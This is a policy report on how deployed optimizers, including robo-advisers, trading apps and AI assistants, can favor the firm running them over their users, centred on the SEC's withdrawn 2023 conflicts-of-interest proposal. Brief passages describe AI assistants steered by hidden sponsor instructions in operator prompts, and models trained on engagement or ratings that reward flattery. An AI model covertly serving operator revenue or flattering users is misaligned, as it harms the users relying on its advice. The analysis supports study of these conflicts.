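# Detecting Whether a Deployed Optimizer Serves Its Operator Over Its User

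## How a system can favor the firm that runs it

Brokerage apps, robo-advisers, search rankings and AI assistants make choices on behalf of the people who use them. A robo-adviser uses an algorithm to pick funds and manage a client's investments, and a hotel comparison site picks which offer goes at the top of the page. The firm running the system often earns more from some of these choices than from others, and users can't see how much that affected the result. This report covers how to detect the influence of the firm's interest and how to remove it from the system.

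The underlying difficulty, which economists call the principal-agent problem, is much older than software. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) describes it as the problem we face when we hand authority to someone whose incentives differ from ours. Patients have it with doctors, and clients have it with lawyers. In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed the automated version by proposing a rule on conflicts of interest in the predictive software that brokers and advisers use. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC in 2023, explained the reasoning in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*: if an app uses a mathematical function to optimize for the firm's interests "and not solely for yours, therein lies a conflict."

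### The score

An *optimizer* is a system that scores possible actions and picks those that score highest, whether a person wrote the scoring formula or the system learned it in training. Its *objective* is the quantity its choices actually maximize, which can differ from the one the firm advertises. The *operator* is the firm that deploys and controls the system. If another company built the underlying model, that company is the *developer*. The *user* is the person the system should be choosing for.

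Write U for the benefit an action brings the user and F for the benefit it brings the operator. The score is then

S = U + λF

where the weight λ (lambda) is how many units of user benefit the system will give up for one unit of operator benefit. At λ = 0 the firm's interest counts for nothing. At λ = 1 a dollar to the firm counts as much as a dollar to the user.

Engineers publish formulas like this openly. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of recommendation methods that serve business goals, includes a rule that ranks items by δ times the user's predicted interest plus (1 − δ) times the item's value to the seller. Dividing by δ gives the score above with λ = (1 − δ)/δ, so a δ of 0.8 means a λ of 0.25. These weights can mislead when the two terms are on different scales. If predicted interest runs from 0 to 1 and profit runs from 0 to 30 dollars, a δ of 0.8 seems to favor the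 user, but profit still dominates the score. Predicted interest also differs from benefit, since people click on many things that do them no good.

Suppose a robo-adviser is choosing one of three funds for a client. U is what the client can expect to gain in a year after fees, and F is what the firm can expect to earn, both in basis points (hundredths of a percent of the money invested). Fund B is the firm's own.

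| Fund | U | F | S at λ = 0 | S at λ = 0.25 | S at λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 60 | 61.25 | 61.5 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| C | 45 | 25 | 45 | 51.25 | 52.5 |

At λ = 0.25 the score includes the firm's interest, but the system still picks Fund A. Funds A and B tie when 60 + 5λ = 50 + 40λ, which gives λ = 10/35, or about 0.29. Above that the system picks Fund B, and the client loses 10 basis points a year, or $10 on $10,000, while the firm gains 35 basis points. The system never picks Fund C, because Fund B is better for both parties. A λ of 0.3 and a λ of 3 lead to the same choice, so someone who sees the system recommend Fund B, and who knows all the U's and F's, learns only that λ is above 0.29.

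People tend to confuse three questions: whether an operator-favoring term is present, whether it changes any choices, and whether anyone intended it. A λ of 0.25 is present in this example but does the client no harm. It would do harm if the menu also included a fund with a U of 58 and an F of 20, because the system would pick that fund over Fund A. The client's loss would be the same whether a product manager typed the number in or the system learned it from data that nobody checked.

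All three questions have answers in the case of Trivago, a hotel comparison site. Its algorithm put significant weight on which booking site paid it the highest fee per click, according to *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, published by Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC. Trivago's own data showed that in 66.8 percent of listings, the top offer was more expensive than another available offer, according to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*. That number alone wouldn't prove harm, since a more expensive room might come with breakfast. But the judge put the loss to Australian consumers at about A$30 million and found the conduct intentional, The New Daily (2022) reported.

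### What the firm earns

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the text of a proposed rule, describes several familiar sources of F in finance. A broker that earns a commission on each trade gains when customers trade more. An adviser that charges a percentage of the assets it manages gains when a client moves retirement savings from an employer's plan into the adviser's account. A firm with its own funds gains when it sells them to customers. Under *revenue sharing*, the company behind an investment product pays the broker or adviser that sells it, which gives the seller a reason to prefer that product over a similar one that comes with no payment.

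In *payment for order flow*, a customer taps "buy" in a trading app, and the broker sends the order to a wholesaler, a trading firm that takes the other side, typically from its own stock of shares. The wholesaler earns the gap between its buying and selling prices and pays the broker a small part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Payment for Order Flow (PFOF) and Broker-Dealer Regulation* (2024) reports that these payments are generally a fraction of a cent per trade but totaled $3.8 billion for the twelve largest US brokers in 2021. The money helped brokers cut commissions from about $40 a trade in the 1990s to zero.

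Payment for order flow could lead a broker to choose the wholesaler that pays it the most over the one that gives the customer the best price. The Congressional Research Service found no consensus in the research on whether customers lose out. One 2022 study placed 85,000 simultaneous orders with five brokers and concluded that the payments do not appear to harm prices. Another found that trades at the best quoted price surged after the United Kingdom effectively banned the practice. Australia and Canada have also banned it.

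The score helps to show what is at stake. Robinhood (2026), in a disclosure of how it routes stock orders, states that it receives the same fixed percentage from every wholesaler it uses. If F is the same for every option, then λF adds the same amount to every score and cannot change which one wins, however large λ is. So equal rates go a long way toward removing the firm's interest from the choice *between wholesalers*. (They don't settle whether all the wholesalers would give customers better prices if they paid brokers less. Robinhood's disclosure mentions that possible trade-off and denies that it affects customers' orders.)

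The firm's interest can also affect what the app encourages people to trade. Ernst and Spatt (2023), in *Payment for Order Flow and the Retail Trading Experience*, point out that brokers earn far more when customers trade options (contracts to buy or sell a security at a set price) than stocks, and that two-thirds of all payment for order flow came from options. The share was similar in 2025, when options accounted for $3 billion of the roughly $4.4 billion that brokers received, as Investment Executive reported. At Robinhood, options brought in $342 million in the second quarter of 2026, or 44 percent of its transaction revenue, according to Finance Magnates' *Remember Robinhood's $65 Million PFOF Fine?*.

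### Where the firm's interest can enter

The most direct way is an explicit weight, λ, that multiplies the firm's revenue in the formula. Trivago's algorithm had one. *Maximizing profit using recommender systems* (2009) proposed letting the seller set how far recommendations may stray from what the customer would like best, and calculated that straying by 10 percent could raise profit by about 22 percent. Other formulas favor the firm without an explicit weight. One method in *Economic Recommender Systems* maximizes profit alone as long as the customer's predicted interest stays above a floor, so any interest beyond the floor doesn't count. Another, by Hosanagar, favors profitable items while a customer trusts the system and returns to the most relevant ones when trust drops too low. In effect, λ rises with trust, so tests that use newly created accounts may not show how the system treats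 loyal customers.

A *proxy* is an input that moves with the firm's interest without naming it. Suppose a brokerage app chooses its notifications to maximize the number of trades. If the broker lives on commissions or order-flow payments, it has built a system that maximizes revenue, even though revenue appears nowhere in the code. Options make this worse because a system that learns to promote "active" products will often promote the ones that pay the broker most.

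The firm can also leave the score alone and change the list of options. If it removes Fund A, the system picks Fund B even at λ = 0. Nothing in the scoring code then favors the firm, but the client is still 10 basis points worse off. A preset constraint works in a similar way. An operator might require every portfolio to keep a certain share in cash at an affiliated bank that profits from the deposits, and let the optimizer allocate the rest without bias. The SEC's 2022 case against Charles Schwab's robo-adviser concerned a cash allocation of this sort.

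Skewed data distorts U itself. The SEC warned in its proposal about data sets biased toward investments that are more profitable for the firm, and about algorithms that drift in that direction over time. A model might learn what suits clients from ten years of sales records at a firm that paid its sales staff bonuses for selling Fund B. If the model then estimates Fund B's U at 62 when the true value is 50, the system picks Fund B even though it gives F no weight. This is probably the most innocent way for a system to favor its firm, and it is hard to spot by reading code.

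For AI assistants, the training reward matters most because a trained model has no separate U and F to inspect. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sorts possible rewards by whose interest they follow. Feedback that tracks benefit to the user creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for that benefit because raters reward a model for agreeing with them. Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict. A human adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but an engagement measure can be what the training maximizes, and Lange argues that current methods struggle to separate that incentive from the advice.

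Finally, written instructions can favor the operator. A shop that builds an assistant on another company's language model can add a line telling it to recommend a sponsor's products, in text that the model reads before the conversation starts and the user never sees. This takes no retraining, and the operator can change the line at any time. This kind of favoritism may also be the easiest to undo. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that a request of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two) from the user removed the effect in every one, though it identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs policy attention. The request only helps users who already suspect that the recommendations are biased.

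Advertising near an assistant's answers differs from advertising inside them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the companies' own statements: ChatGPT may show ads below its responses to some users, Google runs ads around and within its AI Overviews, and Anthropic promises that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses. An ad in a separate box does not necessarily affect the answer above it. Whether it does depends on the system's objective, which can't be determined from the ad's placement.

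### What brokers and advisers owe

US law distinguishes brokers, which carry out trades for customers, from investment advisers, which give advice or manage accounts, often for a percentage of the assets. Robo-advisers are investment advisers, trading apps are generally brokers, and some firms are registered as both.

An investment adviser is a *fiduciary*, which means the law requires it to act in its client's interest. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives, and to monitor the account as far as the relationship calls for. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser not to put its own interest ahead of the client's, and to either eliminate each conflict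 of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship, the client cannot waive it, and it applies to robo-advisers.

A broker's duty is narrower. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule from 2019, applies when a broker recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer. Under the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the broker must disclose the material facts, use reasonable care, have written policies for dealing with conflicts, and have policies for complying with the rule as a whole. A broker that recommends from a restricted menu must disclose the restrictions and prevent them from producing recommendations that put its own interest first. The rule imposes no duty to monitor accounts, according to SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade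 group. It also doesn't cover a notification or a screen design that falls short of a recommendation, a gap that the 2023 proposal was partly meant to address.

The exact wording of the duty matters when writing it as a formula. SIFMA notes that the SEC declined to require brokers to act "without regard to" their own interest and kept the requirement not to place it "ahead of" the customer's. "Without regard to" reads most naturally as λ = 0, while "ahead of" seems to allow a positive λ, though the rule gives no number. At λ = 0.3, the client ends up in the worse fund even though the system weights a dollar for the firm at only 30% of a dollar for the client, which hardly sounds like putting the firm first.

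A firm can have a conflict of interest without intending to favor itself. Both standards define a conflict as an interest that might incline the firm, "consciously or unconsciously," toward advice that is not disinterested. One of the antifraud provisions that enforce an adviser's duty requires proof of intent, but the SEC notes that negligence is enough for another. According to Erickson, chatbots currently owe their users no fiduciary duty.

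None of this makes a firm's revenue suspicious in itself. Fund A pays the firm 5 basis points, and a client who gets Fund A has no reason to complain. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* (2022) states that all brokers and advisers have at least some conflicts of interest with their retail investors, so condemning every conflict would mean condemning the whole industry. An adviser doesn't even have to recommend the cheapest product if it reasonably concludes that other features make a more expensive one better for the client. Lange argues similarly that loyal AI developers can run profitable businesses as long as they don't sacrifice the user's interests to their own.

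Lange is stricter about harm, holding that a trustee who puts trust money into a business she has a stake in breaches her duty even when the investment pays off, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under that conflict. By that reasoning, a λ of 0.25 may already be a wrong, even though Fund A won. Securities law is more forgiving and lets an adviser keep a conflict that the client has knowingly accepted, provided the advice is still in the client's best interest. The two views require different evidence. Showing that the term is present is enough under the strict view, but this usually requires access to the system's internals. The forgiving view requires evidence of how the term affected the advice, which outsiders can sometimes infer from the system's choices alone.

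## The SEC's proposed conflicts rule, step by step

The rule the SEC proposed in 2023 would have required a firm to take the strict view first and search its software for any trace of the firm's own interest. The firm would then have taken the forgiving view, under which it had to address that interest only where it came ahead of the investor's. The rule never took effect, but the proposal is a detailed attempt to turn a duty of loyalty into a procedure a firm can run on its own systems.

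### Where the rule came from

In January 2021, small investors on trading apps helped drive up the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer. Congress held hearings, and some of the concern was about the apps' game-like features and targeted advertising. That August the SEC asked the public about "digital engagement practices," its term for the prompts, tailored marketing and game-like design that apps use to engage investors.

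The SEC later reported in its proposal that it had received more than 2,300 comments. A game designer wrote that trading apps had pulled him from value investing into day trading, and that friends who used them talked "more like gamblers than actual investors." An investor rights clinic at Pace University argued that live price notifications lead people to check their portfolios and then trade more. Robinhood answered that investors can handle conflicts of interest when firms disclose them adequately. It also pointed out that Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply to its model, in which customers choose their own trades. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, wanted guidance on when an app's prompt counts as a recommendation, based on how the technology affects investors' behavior. These letters are better evidence of what people worried about than of how much harm the apps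 did. But Robinhood and NASAA, from opposite sides, had identified the same gap in Regulation Best Interest, which might not cover an app's prompts when customers choose their own trades.

Gensler framed the problem in terms of what he called a firm's "optimization function." In his statement for the SEC, he warned that software can repeat a conflict across the firm's whole customer base. As an example, he said his mother used to dress him in green and his twin brother in red, and he suspected that he might now react less favorably to green prompts. An app could work this out and show him another color. Gensler asked whether it would do so to benefit his investment decisions or the firm's revenue, a difference he could not see on the screen.

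The commissioners voted 3-2 to propose the rule on July 26, 2023. In its announcement, the SEC (2023) stressed that software reaches a broad audience quickly, so a conflict built into it could do more harm than was possible before. The public had until October 10 to comment.

### What the rule covered

The proposal contained two nearly identical rules, one for brokers and one for investment advisers. Both would have applied whenever a firm used a *covered technology* in an *investor interaction*.

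The SEC defined a covered technology as any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes." Those behaviors included buying and selling, trading more often, and referring a friend. The software didn't have to be sophisticated. An investor interaction was any engagement or communication with an investor, including advertising to people who weren't customers yet. It also included trades a robo-adviser made in a client's account, even if the client heard nothing at the time. An interaction counted whether the software dealt with the investor directly or a human broker passed on its output.

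The SEC's examples show roughly where the boundary lay:

| Inside the rule | Outside the rule |
|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that uses past correlations to choose a client's mix of assets | A web page that shows a client's balance and past performance |
| A chatbot that answers questions about whether to buy a security | A chatbot that resets passwords or gives a branch's opening hours |
| Push notifications and game-like prompts that nudge people to trade | Fraud alerts and identity checks that the law requires |
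| A broker's email recommending a product that software picked out | Software that forecasts the firm's own need for cash |
| Licensed language software that drafts advertisements for the firm's services | Order routing, accounting and trade settlement |

The exclusions for legal compliance and basic support applied only to interactions *solely* for those purposes. If a firm let a chatbot that helps customers with passwords also discuss when to buy a stock, the firm would have had to consider all of the chatbot's functions when looking for conflicts.

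The rule would not have covered order routing (in the right-hand column), even though payment for order flow can influence a broker's choice of wholesaler. The SEC regarded routing as a back-office process and noted that brokers already owe customers *best execution*, meaning the most favorable terms reasonably available. The rule would have covered the influence of those payments on what an app encourages people to trade. If a prompt to trade more or to open an options account would raise the firm's profits, the SEC counted the software behind it as indirectly taking the firm's revenue into account.

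The two rules also protected different investors. The broker rule defined an investor as an individual seeking services for personal, family or household purposes. The adviser rule's definition covered any client, plus anyone who invested in a fund the adviser advised.

### Looking for a conflict

A firm would first have had to evaluate each covered technology and identify any conflict of interest. Under the proposed definition, a conflict existed whenever the technology took an interest of the firm into consideration. The SEC said that "the presence of any firm interest in any degree" was enough. Any λ above zero would therefore count as a conflict, including the robo-adviser's harmless 0.25.

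The definition was broad because a firm might not know, without a test, whether a factor that favors it changes the software's output. The risk is easy to see when the software uses three factors and one is the firm's revenue, but harder to see when it uses thousands. A narrower definition would have let firms skip the test because they saw no harm, even though the test was meant to find out whether there was any.

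The SEC also counted some accidental bias toward the firm as a conflict. In its example, a system compares a firm's own funds with identical funds from other companies, using current costs for the firm's funds and older, higher costs for the rest. The system will favor the firm even if nobody intended it to. The SEC did not count the reverse error, which would favor the other companies. The example stretches the definition a little, since a system using outdated costs doesn't obviously take the firm's interest "into consideration." A reviewer would find the problem by checking the recommendations against current costs, but not by searching the inputs for the firm's revenue.

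The definition covered the interests of the firm and of individuals associated with it, but not those of affiliated companies, so it may have missed a likely source of conflicts. The SEC acknowledged that many of its enforcement actions over undisclosed conflicts had involved affiliates, citing the case over the cash in Charles Schwab's robo-adviser portfolios, and asked whether to extend the rule to them. Yet elsewhere in the proposal, it described the Schwab conflict as the type that firms would have to look for. Perhaps the SEC assumed that a firm has an interest in its affiliate's profits, but it didn't write that into the definition.

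The SEC did not prescribe how firms should look for conflicts of interest. For a simple spreadsheet, a firm could check whether the formula gives weight to the firm's revenue. For a more advanced system, it might assign staff who understood both the programming language and the firm's legal duties to read the source code, the documentation and the data. A firm that licensed its software might never see the code. It could rely on detailed documentation, but its own tests would matter more, because the software might do things the documentation left out. Firms would also have had to consider reasonably foreseeable uses beyond the intended one, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent those uses.

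The proposed rule would have required a firm to test the technology before first using it, before any material modification, and periodically after that. Extending a system to new types of assets would have been a material modification, but a bug fix or security patch would not. The SEC was also concerned about *drift*, in which a model's outputs change because its new data differs from its training data. Drift didn't count as a modification, but a firm that knew its model was prone to it might have had to test more often. The SEC didn't set a testing interval, though it asked whether hard-to-explain systems should be tested every 30, 60 or 90 days. It also didn't require a particular method, but it repeatedly suggested A/B tests, which compare a system's output with and without a given factor. It expected some tests to reveal preferences that a system had inherited from the firm's staff.

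### Deciding whether the firm comes first

After finding a conflict, the firm had to determine whether it placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests. The firm didn't have to remove every conflict it found. The SEC called for a judgment based on all the facts and circumstances and gave no numerical weights, so readers have to rely mostly on its examples to understand the test.

In one of the SEC's examples, an adviser builds a financial model of a company to decide whether clients should invest in it. The model shows both the clients' potential return and the performance fee the adviser could earn. Considering the fee is a conflict, but the adviser could conclude that it wasn't putting itself first if considering the fee left the investor no worse off. If the model instead screens out any investment that would pay the adviser too small a fee, clients miss investments with acceptable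 returns. The SEC considered this a clear case of the adviser putting its own interest first.

The same comparison works for the robo-adviser. At a λ of 0.25, the client still gets Fund A, so the firm has a conflict but doesn't have to address it. At 0.30, the client gets Fund B, so the firm has to act. Adding a fund to the menu can also change whether the firm has to act, even if λ stays the same.

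The proposal is less clear about ties, where two investments are equally good for the customer. The SEC described a broker whose algorithm chooses investment ideas to show customers, some of which bring the broker revenue. If the algorithm gives those ideas no extra prominence, the broker can leave it as it is. If it tends to favor them over other options "of equal or better quality," the broker has to fix it. An app that always displays the more profitable of two equally good funds would therefore fail by this reasoning, but it would pass by the reasoning about the fee model, because the customer does equally well with or without the broker's interest in the score. The SEC didn't reconcile the two, and the difference matters because the stricter reading would apply even to a λ so small that it only breaks ties.

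In the most lenient example, a firm's software sends investors a message to "hold steady" during a volatile market, but only after customers have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. The trigger is a proxy for the firm's revenue, so there is a conflict. The SEC still thought the firm could reasonably leave it in place if the message's main purpose was to keep investors from overreacting to short-term moves.

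This relies on the purpose of the message, whereas the fee example relied on the outcome for the client. The trigger looks worse when judged by outcome. If the message helps people, customers in an equally volatile month with few withdrawals don't get that help, because the firm wasn't losing enough money to send it. The firm might reply that heavy withdrawals are a sign of panic, so they come when investors most need calming. That may well be right, and the firm could test it by comparing its trigger with one based on volatility alone and seeing which group of investors did better.

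### Fixing it, and the duty to have noticed

If an interaction put the firm's interest first, the firm had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. It could eliminate the conflict by removing the practice behind it or the information about the firm's interest, or neutralize the effect by leaving that information in the system but preventing it from biasing the output. The SEC judged success by whether the interaction still put the firm's interest first, so λ did not have to be zero. With the original three funds, the robo-adviser's operator could apparently have complied by lowering λ from 0.30 to 0.25.

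The proposed rule would have required the firm to act "promptly." If the firm found the problem before launch, it would have had to fix it before launch. For a system already in use, a change of settings was expected to be quick, while substantial new code could have taken longer, with closer monitoring in the meantime. In some cases, the firm's existing duties might have required it to switch the system off until the problem was fixed.

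The rule made one exception, for conflicts that existed solely because a firm wanted to open a new account. Every firm gains from new customers, and the SEC didn't want to stop firms from seeking them. The exception didn't cover steering people toward margin accounts (which let them invest borrowed money) or options. Some recruitment could still be harmful, as in the SEC's example of a chatbot that solicits only people identified from their online data as heavy gamblers, because they are likely to make risky investments that earn the firm more.

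Firms would also have had to fix conflicts that they *reasonably should have* identified. Without that phrase, they could have complied most easily by not looking hard for conflicts. A firm that looked but reached an unreasonable conclusion would have been responsible too. The rule would have required firms to put their procedures in writing, review them every year, and keep records of their tests and decisions.

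### Black boxes

Even the people who run some systems can't tell which inputs led to an output or how much each one counted. The SEC called these systems black boxes and would have applied the whole rule to them. It wrote that "a firm's lack of visibility would not absolve it" of responsibility. This mattered for software licensed from another company and for large language models, whose training data may include much of the internet.

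Firms could have built in "explainability" features, which show why a model reached a particular result, or restricted who used the system and for what. They could also have run the system with and without certain groups of data. If the results were the same, the firm might reasonably conclude that those data didn't harm investors, without working out how the model used them. If the firm still couldn't tell whether the system put the firm's interest first, the SEC expected it generally to assume that it did and either neutralize the possible conflict, for instance by giving more weight to information that favors the investor, or stop using the system.

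So doubt would have counted against the firm. That seems sensible, because the firm can at least rerun the system and change the inputs, while outsiders can see very little. But the SEC wasn't certain that its approach was feasible. It asked commenters whether it was right that firms could build explainability into their models. It also acknowledged that firms using black boxes might not meet the requirements if they couldn't identify every conflict, so the rule could have effectively banned some products.

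### Why disclosure was not enough

Disclosure alone would not have satisfied the proposed rule, even where existing law accepts it from advisers. An accurate disclosure about complex software that keeps learning from customers' behavior could be long, highly technical and always changing, and investors might not understand it. Software could also spread a conflict faster than a firm could warn people about it. And a warning may do little where the problem is psychological rather than a lack of information.

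The argument from speed is the weakest of these, since software can deliver a warning as fast as a nudge. The argument from complexity is much stronger. Robinhood's claim that investors can handle adequately disclosed conflicts holds only if somebody can describe the conflict. A firm can easily disclose that certain funds pay it to sell them. But if a model has learned from old sales records to favor the firm's products, the firm may not know, and customers can't consent to something nobody has told them about. Existing law partly addresses this problem by requiring an adviser to take other steps to deal with a conflict it can't explain well enough for a client to give informed consent. The proposal would have made such steps compulsory for software whenever the firm's interest came first, though the SEC did ask whether disclosure might suit some conflicts better than others.

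### The withdrawal, and what still applies

On June 12, 2025, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others. The withdrawal took effect on June 17. The SEC said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of the proposals and would publish a new one if it decided to act in any of these areas. It gave no reasons for the withdrawal, and did not endorse the industry's objections or deny that the conflicts exist.

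Proskauer, a law firm, observed that most people had already doubted that the new commission would adopt the proposals. The formal withdrawal still mattered because the SEC would now have to start again, whereas the previous commission had sometimes reopened comments on an old proposal and then gone straight to a final rule. Proskauer thought the rapid adoption of AI might eventually lead the SEC to start again, though probably with a very different rule. *One Fell Swoop SEC Erases Ambitious Gensler Era Rulemaking Agenda*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields, connects the withdrawal to the "regulatory freeze" that the Trump administration ordered on January 20, 2025. That explanation fits the range of proposals the SEC dropped the same day, which included cybersecurity, environmental disclosures and shareholder votes, topics that have little to do with brokerage apps.

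The batch also included proposals for a new best execution standard, auctions of retail customers' orders, and checks on the outside companies that advisers rely on. The conflicts rule had left order routing to other rules, and the SEC withdrew the proposals to strengthen those rules at the same time.

No firm's legal duties changed that day, since the conflicts rule had never been in force. Advisers remain fiduciaries, and brokers must still follow Regulation Best Interest when they make recommendations. The SEC noted in 2023 that existing obligations apply to covered interactions in which a firm uses predictive software. A broker recommending a stock must also disclose the material adverse facts it knows of, which can include its own financial interest. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, urged firms in a 2020 report on AI to supervise these tools for conflicts of interest, among other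 things. It added in 2021 that brokers must still supervise any function they outsource to a vendor.

SEC staff do check whether advisers meet these duties. In November 2021, they reported that they had sent deficiency letters to nearly all the advisers they examined that give advice electronically, most often over compliance programs, including testing. But no rule specifically requires firms to test whether their own interests influence their software. The gap is widest for trading apps' prompts, which can fall outside Regulation Best Interest altogether.

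State regulators have a less developed position. In a 2021 letter, NASAA supported guidance based on the effects of technology. The SEC's 2023 proposal would not have helped clients of smaller advisers that register with states, because it applied only to advisers that had to register with the SEC.

Since the withdrawal, the SEC has dealt with the subject mainly through its examiners, who inspect firms and publish their priorities each year. Their fiscal 2026 priorities renewed the focus on fiduciary standards and Regulation Best Interest and also covered AI and automated investment tools, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Examinations Announces 2026 Exam Priorities*. AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities* reported that examiners planned to check whether firms describe their AI accurately. Such a check might expose a firm that falsely advertises its software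 as unbiased, but is less likely to expose one that makes no claims about its software.

The SEC released its fiscal 2027 exam priorities in October 2026. They use the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, according to *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026). *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will look at advisers' fee conflicts and brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest. On AI, Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* describes a review of firms' defenses against attackers, not of whose interests the software serves.

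The SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), a guide for financial advisers. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reported that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked Atkins in 2026 for the SEC's view of AI agents that trade or give advice at retail brokerages, a practice they wrote "raises serious questions for investor protection." The 2023 rule would probably have covered such an agent if the brokerage itself ran it, because discretionary trading in a customer's account counted as an investor interaction. The brokerage would then have had to test the agent for conflicts before its first trade.

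## Objections to the rule, and how well they hold

Most commenters on the SEC's proposal wanted it dropped. SIFMA's *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors* reports nearly 100 written submissions, mostly from industry and strongly opposed. The supporters included state regulators and Better Markets (2024), a nonprofit founded after the 2008 financial crisis to push for reform. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* reports that consumer advocates also backed the rule, while financial firms warned that it could restrict access to retirement products.

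Most of the objections were to this particular rule, but a few would apply to any version of it. If nobody can tell whether software takes its operator's interest into account, or how much testing would settle the question, better drafting wouldn't help.

### Spreadsheets, calculators and the abacus

Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, argued in the SEC's *Through the Looking Glass* that the definition of a covered technology could include spreadsheets, commonly used software and math formulas. Mark Uyeda, the other dissenter, called the proposal "breathtakingly broad" in the SEC's *Statement on the Proposals*. He thought it might cover an electronic calculator or even an abacus, and that firms would spend countless hours documenting why their calculators had no conflicts of interest. SIFMA told the SEC that the rule would burden many routine practices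 unrelated to the harms the SEC feared.

Better Markets replied that the rule left out mundane tools such as spreadsheets, because it covered only technology that guides or predicts investment behavior, and only in dealings with investors. But the SEC's own examples of covered technology included a spreadsheet, as Peirce points out in her notes. NASAA (2023), the state regulators' association, also read the rule as leaving out simple tools, but conceded that the critics had a point, since cautious firms could waste time on technologies that worry no one.

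NASAA suggested limiting the definition to technology that, because of how it works, is designed to generate a conflict or could generate one. It reasoned that when a broker consults a spreadsheet of fees, any intent to favor the firm is the broker's own. But under this limit, a firm would have to check its technology for conflicts to learn whether the rule required that check. A spreadsheet can also do more than list fees. It could hold the robo-adviser's scoring formula, with λ in a single cell. If λ were set to 0.30, the client would get Fund B and lose as much as if a neural network had chosen it.

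The critics were right that the definition covered spreadsheets, but it's less clear that covering them was a mistake. Spreadsheets are about the easiest kind of software to check, since a firm can read the formula. The rule would have wasted effort on paperwork for tools like Uyeda's calculator, which contain no information about the firm's earnings. The SEC could have avoided this by exempting fixed formulas whose inputs neither include the firm's revenue nor serve as a proxy for it.

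### Whether existing duties were enough

Uyeda considered the rule "wholly unnecessary." Only four years earlier, the SEC had adopted Regulation Best Interest, detailed guidance on advisers' fiduciary duty, and a form meant to encourage professionals and clients to discuss conflicts. SIFMA wrote that the SEC had offered no meaningful evidence of shortcomings in those protections. The US Chamber of Commerce told the SEC that the proposal was "entirely unworkable" and failed to consider existing regulation of recommendations.

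The obvious reply is that much of what trading apps do isn't a recommendation. Better Markets argued that game-like features mostly encourage people to trade in general, without steering them to a particular security, so Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply. NASAA pointed out that in 2021 SIFMA had filed a brief supporting Robinhood in a Massachusetts case, arguing that Robinhood's activities were neither investment advice nor recommendations. That position is hard to reconcile with the claim that the duties attached to recommendations protect app users. SIFMA wasn't quite contradicting itself, since it also relied on the rules for marketing communications. But a notification that a stock is up 6 percent today can be accurate even if the firm sent it because such messages get people to trade.

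Opponents came close to conceding that existing standards leave a gap. A coalition of trade groups wrote in September 2023 that the proposal appeared to cover the same conduct as those standards, except for fund investors and brokerage customers who choose their own trades. Uyeda said the SEC should have narrowed the rule to broker interactions that aren't recommendations. The objection that the rule duplicates existing standards is much stronger for advisers, who already owe a fiduciary duty across the whole relationship.

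Broughel and Berlau (2023), writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the evidence of harm. They found that it consisted of one robo-adviser case, many public comments, and research on overtrading that didn't show that predictive software was the cause. The SEC hadn't defined how much trading was excessive. They also argued that regulators can infer what investors want only from what investors do, so nobody can prove that a nudged trade went against the investor's preferences.

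The rule's critics were right that the evidence of widespread harm from software was thin. NASAA reported that in a 2021 examination, most of the brokers surveyed didn't discuss cheaper or less risky products when they recommended complex, costly and risky ones. That is a worrying finding about sales practices, but it could just as easily justify enforcing the existing rule. Better Markets cited Robinhood's $7.5 million settlement with Massachusetts in January 2024 over allegations that it had encouraged inexperienced investors to place risky trades. This case is more relevant, but it involves only one firm, and the state acted without the SEC's rule.

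Broughel and Berlau wanted comprehensive evidence of a consistent pattern of malpractice across much of the industry. Such evidence would be hard to get before anyone runs the tests, and usually only firms can run them. The lack of evidence is a better argument for starting with a duty to test and keep records than for doing nothing. The argument from preferences is fair when applied to someone who enjoys trading on an app, but not to a robo-adviser's client who ends up in Fund B. She never chose between the funds, so her behavior doesn't show that she prefers it.

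### Disclosure

Peirce found the SEC's reasons for rejecting disclosure in many ways the most troubling part of the proposal. Securities law is based on the idea that informed investors can think for themselves, and she thought the SEC no longer believed it. She asked where else regulation would have to change if people can't resist prompts designed around their psychology.

The SEC's psychological argument has no obvious limit. But Peirce overstated the SEC's position when she summarized it as "disclosure is of no use to investors," because the passages she quotes are only about software whose conflicts keep changing. The trade groups correctly objected that Congress had told the SEC to facilitate "simple and clear disclosures" about conflicts, but the same provision also lets the SEC prohibit or restrict certain conflicts.

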